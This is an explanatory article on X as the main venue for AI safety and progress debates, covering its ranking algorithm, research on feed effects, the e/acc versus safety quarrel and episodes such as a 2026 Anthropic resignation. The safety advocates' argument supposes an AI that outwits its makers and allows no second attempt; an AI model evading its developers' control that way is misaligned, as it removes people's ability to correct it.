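# X (formerly Twitter) as the main place where AI safety and AI progress are debated

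## Who debates AI on X, and why they gathered there

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social platform where people publish short public messages and reply to one another. Users can follow most accounts without asking permission, and a graduate student can reply to a company's chief scientist in front of thousands of readers. "AI Twitter" is still the informal name for the loose group of accounts that discuss artificial intelligence there. They belong to academics, staff and heads of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), safety advocates who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, people who want it built faster, investors, journalists and many anonymous users.

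Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. His AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acquired X on March 28, 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX has since gone public, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the third quarter, lists its shares on the Nasdaq. The staff of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore do much of their public arguing on a platform owned by a competitor.

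### AI Twitter before Musk

Axios noted in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* that researchers and technology executives were an influential part of Twitter long before Elon Musk bought it. His purchase closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the people who then found themselves competing were already following one another.

For *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 539,743 English-language posts from 2015 to 2022 that carried hashtags such as "Ethical AI". Volume was low in the first two years, rose from 2017 and peaked in early 2020. Most of the posts came from Europe and the United States, where they came mainly from California, New York and Massachusetts. The count leaves out posts without hashtags, and researchers mostly talk to each other without them, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the size of the debate.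 By 2020 there was enough material for a monthly digest, AIhub's *AI in tweets* (2020), whose June issue was about bias in machine learning.

That choice came from a quarrel over PULSE, a Duke University model that takes a low-resolution photograph of a face and generates a sharp face that matches it when scaled down. On June 19, 2020, a user posted a demo that anyone could run. The next day, another user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and posted the result, a white man's face. VentureBeat reported that other outputs gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and showed Muhammad Ali as white.

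Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, attributed this to the training data. He wrote that the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's team on ethical AI, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

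The exchange, which the online AI magazine The Gradient reconstructed post by post, raised a real technical question about where bias comes from. LeCun argued that bias used to come in through engineers' choices, because they designed by hand the features a system looks for. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, he said, which leaves the data as the main source. His critics answered that the effect of the data always depends on engineers' choices too. El Mahdi El Mhamdi offered a counterexample in which the data stay the same and only the engineer's choice of objective changes. If a system is trained on the whole American population to minimise the average error, almost every face it makes will look white, but if it is trained to minimise the median error, more of them might look black.

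LeCun came back with a thread of 17 posts. He denied ever having meant that data were the only cause, listed five (data, features, architecture, objective and deployment), and ended by asking for a discussion without emotion. Gebru left the conversation at that point. Some readers saw a man lecturing a Black woman on her own specialty and then correcting her tone. Others saw a scientist arguing in good faith with a mob. LeCun apologised on June 25 for the way he had communicated, and a few days later, as Synced, in *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), reported, he announced that he was leaving and asked everyone to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics. (He later returned.)

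An anonymous user had found a flaw, and leading researchers had argued heatedly about its cause. In the same eleven days, less time than a journal would have needed to find a reviewer, the Duke team amended its paper. In the new version, the team acknowledged that the underlying generator produces white faces far more often than others. They also included a model card, a short standard document on where a model works and where it fails, which Gebru had helped to introduce the year before.

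### What a forum does better

The obvious alternative for this kind of argument is LessWrong, a discussion forum founded in 2009 where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. Essays there often run to several thousand words, with votes and nested comments underneath, and a good reply may arrive days or weeks later. Writers can set out their premises and answer objections in advance. On Twitter in 2020, LeCun had to split one argument into 17 posts of at most 280 characters each, and readers could share any of them without the rest.

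Many lab employees who would never write a forum essay will answer a question on X in a sentence, sometimes within minutes of a release. Axios described new models, papers, job moves and technical disputes circulating on the platform in real time, with the people responsible for the news debating it before the rest of the press catches up. Some of the field's vocabulary also started there. The researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding", for letting an AI write software from loose instructions, in a 2025 post. A safety advocate on X can also expect a reply from someone who finds the whole worry silly, whereas a forum tends to collect people who already share its assumptions.

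Most serious participants seem to write their arguments at length elsewhere and then debate them on X.

### A map of the network

In November 2025, Matt Brooks and Niki Dupuis tried to establish who takes part in the AI debate and what they believe. Brooks, who handled the X part, started with about 50 accounts he had picked by hand as firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He found more through the lists of whom each account follows, then gave every account an authority score modeled on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A follow counts for more when it comes from an account that itself scores highly.

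That procedure on its own would drift towards people who are merely famous. To prevent this, Brooks had a language model read up to 1,000 posts from each account and rate how much, and how well, the person wrote about AI. He removed organisations and ranked them separately. He also removed every individual with more than 300,000 followers, on the ground that such accounts are too popular to say anything about a niche. For the top 740 or so accounts that remained he gathered the most recent posts, up to 1,000 each and none from before March 2023. That made 400,000 posts, with a median of 479 per account. A model then summarised each person's views on AI, and Brooks clustered the summaries into five groups:

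- The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within five to ten years. Its members think the risks could be catastrophic but that testing, outside audits and competent government institutes can contain them while development goes on.
- The "High P(doom)ers" take their name from p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. They hold that superintelligence kills everyone by default and want an international moratorium.
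- The "Frontier Capability Maximizers" believe that more computing power, more data and better algorithms lead directly to AGI. To them safety is an engineering problem that developers solve by releasing systems and fixing them, and it matters that responsible companies get there first.
- The "Open Source Democratizers" worry most about a few closed labs controlling the technology. They want developers to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and want governments to regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone.
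- The "Paradigm Skeptics" think language models lack basic parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, and will not grow into AGI. They would put the attention on harms that exist now, such as bias and the exploitation of workers.

Brooks also counted the websites that people linked to most often in a pool of text from X, Substack and two discussion forums. OpenAI's site came first, and the Alignment Forum, a more technical forum related to LessWrong, came fifth.

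The map is more useful as a list of positions than as a census. It was built outward from 50 accounts that one person admired, and people tend to follow accounts they find worth reading, so a group with few links to those accounts would score low however active it was. The groups are based on a model's summaries, and posts are hard to summarise. In a companion study of two other platforms, Dupuis found that the model sometimes read jokes or sarcasm as the opposite of what was meant. The groups are also broad. LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end, and Gebru, who studies the damage AI does today, would probably both be placed among the skeptics. The e/acc movement, which formed on Twitter in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible, has no group of its own.

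The follower limit distorts the picture most. Digg, once a popular site for sharing links, relaunched in 2026 as a digest of AI news based on its own map. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, it tracks 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen by their connections on X, with Sam Altman of OpenAI at the top. Brooks's rules exclude Altman because he has millions of followers. A map without Altman, Musk, Karpathy or LeCun shows who discusses AI closely, but it omits the people whose posts most of the others are discussing.

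### Who left

Such a map also shows little about people leaving X. The five groups leave out anyone who stopped posting before March 2023, and by then the first wave of users unhappy with Musk had already gone.

Dupuis's companion study offers some indirect evidence by comparing Bluesky and Truth Social, two smaller platforms whose users left Twitter for political reasons, Bluesky's from the left and Truth Social's from the right. He filtered about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social for real discussion of AI. He then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to extract some 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform and grade their tone. In the published text, 64% of Bluesky's claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% of Truth Social's.

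Those figures may be a misreading. A reader pointed out that the accompanying chart seemed to show 64% of Bluesky's claims as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, with a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social. The reply was that the work had been quick and exploratory and the Truth Social data were not very good, but that the near absence of anything positive on Bluesky was a firmer result. Dupuis had also searched the Bluesky posts by hand and struggled to find any that clearly treated AI as a force for good. The 64-to-15 contrast should carry little weight until someone redoes the analysis, but the scarcity of positive claims on Bluesky would probably hold up.

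This fits the common impression that critics of the AI industry, including ethics researchers and other academics, left X more readily than enthusiasts did. It is far from proof, because the sample covered everyone who mentioned AI and did not single out researchers, let alone those who had once been on Twitter. It also suggests why safety advocates had little reason to follow them. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed the idea that AI might become dangerously capable. Some Truth Social users took the idea seriously, but hardly anyone who builds AI is there to argue with.

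The general public has been drifting away too, at least on phones. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that in January 2026 X had 125 million daily users on mobile devices worldwide, while Threads, Meta's rival service, had 141.5 million. B2B News' *Threads tops X in mobile daily users* (2026) reported that X's mobile figure had fallen 11% in a year while that of Threads had grown by more than a third. It also reported that X still led narrowly on American phones and had about 149 million daily visits on the web, against about 9 million for Threads. The web figure may be more relevant for people who work at a desk, as most AI researchers do.

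SpaceX gave investors a larger figure of about 550 million monthly users as of March 2026, but that total covers X and Grok together. Social Media Today compared it with the 600 million that X had been claiming for itself. AI Twitter is a tiny part of the platform by any of these measures, and its members have stayed for one another, so a fall in the general audience matters little to them.

### Who arrived

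*Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X* (Yang, 2026) describes staff of Chinese labs joining the platform to explain their work, recruit and influence the international conversation. A quick search turned up around 30 accounts whose owners claimed to work at Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, including two of its cofounders. Staff of Minimax, Z.ai and DeepSeek also post there. Many joined after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous around the world in early 2025.

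They told Yang that they lacked a good place to talk in China. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that once attracted experts, has turned towards fiction, and the audience on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform, is less technical. One Moonshot researcher complained that when the company published a paper in March 2026, Chinese users gossiped about the authors' ages and parents (one author was 17), while foreign readers discussed the method. These views come from people who had already chosen X, and there is also a commercial motive for posting. Tiezhen Wang, an independent analyst also interviewed by Yang, had advised Moonshot in 2025 to promote its researchers on social media because readers care more about a person than a company announcement.

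Wang added that the Chinese researchers were filling a gap left by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who now post less about how they design and train their models because their employers treat such things as secrets. X may still be where lab insiders think aloud, but on other subjects. Western lab staff still announce products there, argue about policy and sometimes resign in a thread, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September 2026.

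Chief executives have also come to X. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, opened an account in July 2026 and immediately used it to support open models. John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, has joined. Mark Zuckerberg resumed posting in 2026 on an account he had barely used since 2009, even though his company, Meta, owns Threads, which is larger than X on phones.

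## How X ranks posts, and what changed under Musk

Most people who open X see the For You feed first. Software picks and orders its posts for each reader, and many come from accounts the reader has never followed. Readers can still see posts in chronological order, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that they now have to turn this on manually. He reads X through a list of accounts he picked himself. For readers who stay with the default, the ranking largely determines whether a researcher's post reaches anyone beyond her followers.

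### From a post to a feed

X builds a separate feed for each person who opens the app, so a researcher's careful summary of a new paper has no single rank. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, traces in detail how X builds the feed, step by step.

The system starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the reader follows, and another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts for ones that suit the reader's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts, according to the notes that X (2026) published with its May release.

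Phoenix also does the ranking. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, an early xAI language model. For every candidate it estimates the chance that this reader will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on, about sixty predictions in all. X multiplies each predicted chance by a fixed number, the ranking weight, and adds up the results:

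score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The weights below are from August 2026. The probabilities are invented and describe a reader who might see either the careful summary or a provocative post about the same paper.

| Engagement | Weight | Summary: chance | Summary: points | Provocation: chance | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
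| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.103 | | 0.244 |

The reader is more likely to like the summary and less likely to dismiss it, yet the provocation scores more than twice as high, mostly because of replies. A report has a weight of −234, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of one would lower the provocation's score to 0.010 and erase its lead. These weights most favor posts that annoy people enough to reply but not enough to report them. Mowshowitz says his viral posts were always "at least a little bit toxic" and left room for people to tell him he was wrong.

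The weights multiply the predicted chances that a particular reader will like or report a post. The formula doesn't use the number of likes or reports the post already has, so a claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, is wrong. The chance of a report is usually so small that it needs a large weight to matter at all. Mass reporting might still hurt a post through moderation or by changing what the model learns.

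X then adjusts this sum to get the final score. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%, which disadvantages anyone who posts all day about a model launch. X can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. The system then selects 50 posts, checks them against visibility rules that are stricter for accounts the reader doesn't follow, and gives the reader 35.

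In July 2026 X raised the reply weight for original posts by mutuals (people who follow each other) from 5 to 20. With the figures above, a mutual's careful summary would score 0.178, about the same as a stranger's provocation (0.183 after the 0.75 factor), while a mutual's provocation would score 0.844. The change seems to have made posts from acquaintances more visible. Mowshowitz found that accounts he follows supplied 37% of the first 300 items in his feed, up from 27% in April. Three people who did a similar count in February got between 5% and 16%. These samples are tiny, but an informal network like AI Twitter depends on its members seeing one another's posts.

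### What the published code shows

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes how that system drew about 1,500 candidate posts, half of them from followed accounts, and passed them through a simple ranker and then a neural network. The score was already a weighted sum, in which a reply had a weight of 13.5, or 27 times that of a like. The August 2026 weights reduced the advantage of replies to tenfold, except between mutuals.

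In 2023, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that key parameters and the trained model were missing from the released code. The technologist Anil Dash told Fortune that the release was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code). The company updated the code in 2025 and then replaced the system.

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land (2026) reported that the code appeared on January 20. In the next notes, dated May 15, X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relied on the transformer. It also released a small trained version of the model that outsiders can run, but still published the formula without its weights.

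X published the weights and filters on August 13, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the earlier code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also introduced a page called "Under the Hood", where people who post at least ten times a month can download a file showing whether the system has labeled their account or posts. An AI researcher who suspects that X is hiding her posts can therefore partly check this herself.

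The published code doesn't fully show how X ranks posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the 2025 version, notes that the files contain only default values. X sets the real values while the system is running and can vary them between groups of users. The code also calls on services that X did not release, such as the user database. Critics cited in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, add that any bias would lie more in the trained model than in the code around it. That objection has become stronger since X handed nearly everything to one network, because source code doesn't show what a network has learned. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk said in July that outside reviewers would be able to check the running system against the code. Until they do, the August weights are X's own description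 of its system, though they are much more informative than anything other large platforms usually offer.

### Paid reach, links and long posts

Musk began selling verification, the blue tick that used to mark well-known accounts, within weeks of buying Twitter. By default, the March 2023 code multiplied the score of a subscriber's posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. CSMaP relayed a warning that American regulators might count this as paid promotion and require a label. Social Media Today still found an advantage for verified users in a later version of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions no such multiplier in its account of the August 2026 code, but X's system does look up whether an author is verified, and the model could in principle have learned to favour people who pay. Mowshowitz puts the number of subscribers at about 6.5 million and says they write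 most of the posts. If so, paying gives an AI commentator less of an edge over rivals than it did in 2023, since most of them presumably pay too.

The treatment of links probably matters more to people who debate AI, because their full arguments are often in a paper or an essay elsewhere. In April 2023 Substack, which hosts many AI newsletters, announced a service for short posts that looked a lot like Twitter. Within days, Twitter stopped users from liking, replying to or reposting posts that linked to Substack, and put safety warnings on the links. Musk denied blocking anything and accused Substack of trying to copy much of Twitter's database, which Substack's chief executive called untrue. Twitter lifted the restrictions after a few days, but the episode showed writers that their access to readers depended on the owner's view of a competitor.

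Links in general did badly for much longer. Nikita Bier, X's head of product until the summer of 2026, said the company stopped demoting them in 2025. A small test by the political commentator Philippe Lemoine partly supports him. Lemoine concluded that Twitter throttled links around 2023, then suppressed them almost completely, and dropped the explicit penalty in spring or summer 2025. He thinks posts with links still tend to do poorly because of what the system measures. The August weights fit this explanation. Opening a link counts for 0.2, less than half as much as a like, and a reader who leaves for another site stops replying and reading on X.

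Bier and the statistician Nate Silver argued publicly about the result. Silver pointed to a New York Times post on original reporting about Iran that had 94 likes after 45 minutes, although the newspaper had 53 million followers. Bier answered that the article was behind a paywall, and that a post will naturally rank lower if only 0.1% of users can get value from it. By that standard, a link to a dense alignment paper would rank lower too, even if the few hundred people who can use it are all on X.

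X would rather have people publish on the platform itself. Subscribers have been able to write posts of up to 25,000 characters since June 2023, and in 2024 X added Articles, a format for essays. The ranking gives some credit for reading time. Each predicted second adds 0.004, so half a minute adds 0.12, slightly more than the total score of the careful summary above. This comparison is rough because X may rescale the predictions. Mowshowitz finds that people rarely even click like on his long posts, and he asks readers to reply to his articles because replies help so much.

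### The price of studying X

Many earlier studies of Twitter relied on free access to its data, which the company ended in 2023. Its plans for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In February 2026 X began to charge by use. Reading a post costs half a cent, and a search costs another five cents. X later added a fee of 20 cents for posts containing a link. Mowshowitz concludes that statistical analysis is not possible at a reasonable price.

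That seems too pessimistic for a funded team. Excluding the link fee, the posts behind Matt Brooks's map of the AI debate would cost about $2,000, and the posts Wei and colleagues collected would cost about $2,700. Such costs are a serious obstacle for students and unpaid enthusiasts, who have done much of the work on AI Twitter so far.

### What the feed does to readers

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feed promotes posts that fit its readers' values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. They also rated their own values on a standard scale covering 19 values, such as caring and tradition. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, and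 the researchers compared each person's values with those the feed promoted.

Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values the feed promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very slight match for Republicans. The team's explanation is that people liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, and the system may have counted those replies as interest and shown them more such posts.

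The study was observational, so it cannot establish that this loop exists, and its evidence on replies is thin. It covers 961 actions by 149 people, and if the reported share of 6.8% applies to those actions, only about 65 were replies. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the findings by saying that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts show the opposite pattern.

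Bier responded that the finding was out of date. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he agreed that replying angrily had brought people more ragebait, but said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the reply weight, which makes it four times as large, not fifteen. Bier gave no data for the drop in ragebait. His admission about the earlier system is more convincing, because it goes against the company's interest and agrees with previous work. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that users were less likely to prefer the political posts the engagement-based feed chose for them, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

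The evidence that the feed changes opinions is firmer. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving in the other direction had little effect.

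The asymmetry seems to have arisen because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in which party people supported. An earlier experiment with Meta found little effect from switching an algorithm off, but it could not show whether early exposure had already shaped people's views, as Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) points out.

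Neither study measured the AI debate, and both used data from before X introduced its current ranker, so they do not show that the feed pushes people towards accelerationism or towards alarm about AI. The finding most likely to apply to AI Twitter today is that the feed affects which accounts people follow. Someone who discovers AI Twitter through the For You feed may well build a list of accounts that still reflects the ranking long after she stops using that feed.

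One study of AI posts, *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026), reported that executives and researchers who are optimistic about AI and work got about three times as much engagement per post as critics of AI layoffs, but its method is unreliable. Bose chose the 20 accounts by hand, and several returned no posts. The average follower counts for the main sample of 96 posts exactly match a sample with 49 posts from Sundar Pichai of Google, 12 from Sam Altman and all 35 "labour" posts from a single technology journalist. The reported gap mostly reflects the high engagement that famous chief executives get. Neither a keyword search nor a comparison on Reddit showed a difference.

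### Musk's conflict of interest

Because Musk owns X, he can control how many people see his AI competitors' posts. The clearest evidence that he might use this control concerns his own posts. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had raised the ranking of his posts by a factor of 1,000, after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. Musk said reports of an abnormal boost were false. The code Twitter published the next month contained a label for posts by Musk, along with labels for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and they removed them the day the code was published.

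Two Australian researchers, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, later found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% from around July 13, 2024, well above the rise for other prominent accounts. Trump survived a shooting that day, and Musk endorsed him. The timing raises the suspicion that X began boosting Musk's posts, but a surge of genuine interest after these events would look much the same from outside.

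*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes no special rule for Musk in the August 2026 code, though X could apply a setting on its own servers without it appearing in that code. It is also unknown whether posts about Claude or ChatGPT get less reach than comparable posts about Grok. To find out, someone would need view counts for many closely matched posts and would have to buy most of those counts from X.

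## How posts and quarrels become public events

X's ranking algorithm determines how widely a post spreads on the platform. Whether newspapers and politicians pick it up depends more on who responds to it and what is already in the news.

### Accelerationists and safety advocates, 2022–2023

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022 among a few mostly anonymous accounts. The name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many safety advocates belonged. The best-known account, Beff Jezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the chip company Extropic. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023.

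Verdon and his co-writers started from thermodynamics. Some physicists think matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into structures that absorb and dissipate more of it. The founders of e/acc saw life, markets and intelligence as later stages of this process, and concluded that civilisation should keep capturing more energy and producing more intelligence. They also said they had no particular loyalty to biological bodies as the home of intelligence. *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum essay that collected the positions, describes a lot of noise, mainly on X, about how relaxed the movement seemed about human extinction.

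The practical case for e/acc doesn't depend on this physics and is harder to dismiss. Accelerationists argue that technology has produced most of the gains in health and wealth of the last two centuries, so people die when cures are delayed. They also argue that officials who write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet will probably regulate the wrong things. Stopping AI everywhere would require controlling who may own powerful computers, which they see as a route to tyranny. They would rather have many AI systems, controlled by many different people, that keep one another in check.

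Safety advocates tend to agree about technology in general, but they reply that trial and error only works if somebody survives the error, and an AI that can outwit its makers may not allow a second attempt. Many competing systems offer no protection if nobody can control any of them, and competition gives every developer a reason to cut testing short. They accept that people will die because of a delay of some years, but humanity can still have the benefits afterwards, which it can't if it is extinct. As for the physics, they argue that dissipating energy well doesn't make something desirable, since a forest fire does that too.

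Accelerationists answer that the extinction argument would justify stopping almost anything that someone can claim has a small chance of causing doom. The dispute arguably comes down to two questions of fact: whether people could recover from the first serious failure, and whether governments could enforce a slowdown without acquiring dangerous powers.

 

The two sides' positions are hard to argue in a short post, and they found quicker ways to tell each other apart. Accelerationists added "e/acc" to their profile names, and some supporters of a pause added a pause-button symbol. "Doomer" and "decel" became the standard insults. People also traded p(doom) figures, which look like measurements but often refer to different things. One person's 10% may be the chance that everyone dies within ten years, and another's the chance that humans lose control of their future this century. *Varieties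 of Doom* declines to give a figure publicly for this reason, and separates doom into seven layers. In the outermost layer, machines meet every social and emotional need better than other people do, and nobody has to die.

Wealthy supporters helped spread the quarrel beyond the platform. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put e/acc in his profile. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, many users saw it as a fight between the two camps, although the board said he had not been consistently candid with it. The New York Times wrote about both e/acc and p(doom) in December. By then Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a compromise he called d/acc, which would speed up defensive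 technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of dangerous ones.

### The Erdős problems, October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, repeated the report, calling the problems "previously unsolved".

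Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun made fun of it. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood his colleague. By the end of the weekend the technology press had reported the story.

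Few false claims are corrected that quickly. This one was specific, the person who maintained the list was on X, and OpenAI's rivals were happy to spread his answer. But the correction also made it easy to conclude that GPT-5 had done nothing. Finding an old proof in a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful work, and the original report had described it fairly.

The episode is also a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics now. AI has since solved many problems that really were open, including some in manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among the breakthroughs of 2026.

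### David Sacks and Jack Clark, October 2025

That same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay based on a talk he gave in Berkeley. He described himself as optimistic and afraid, and compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature that people should not mistake for a predictable machine. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

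The charge has a serious argument behind it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company that already does these things has little to change to comply, so it may like the law more than a rival starting from nothing would. Fear of AI also helps a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals.

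Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the company preferred a single national standard, supported much of the administration's AI policy and had contracts with the government. He pointed out that the main duties in SB 53 don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, at least for this law. It can't show whether Anthropic's warning was sincere or self-serving, since either motive would have led the company to support the bill.

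Sacks told the industry how the White House saw Anthropic in a post, without a hearing or formal notice, and the company had to answer in public. Reid Hoffman, a prominent investor and Democratic donor, took Anthropic's side, which made the argument more partisan. But Sacks was mostly stating a policy the administration already had. Its allies had tried to block state AI laws that summer and lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. In December Trump signed an order against such laws, and he would probably have done so without any quarrel on X.

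### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

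His argument was more careful than that phrase. He thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure of the race, but, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, he did not call it fake. In his account, people in the race see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He objected to private companies making this decision alone, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary. In his most repeated line, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

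Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to later. Axios called him a whistleblower, but the thread is evidence of what lab staff believe and reveals no particular misconduct.

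Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, confirmed parts of the account in his own thread, according to Fortune (2026). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate".

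These replies are strong evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly common inside the company, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and colleagues influence one another. Lambert, in Interconnects, vouches for Coxon's good faith but thinks working in the labs distorts employees' forecasts. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but worries about biological risks and attacks on infrastructure.

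### From X to television

Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, so Axios's account that two employees posting on X had kicked off the entire news cycle is incomplete. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, relays a finding by sceptics that the story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had also asked safety groups to help spread it. He considers this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the result.

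Coxon soon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and, on September 13, appeared on ABC's Sunday politics programme. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he had started drafting it earlier.

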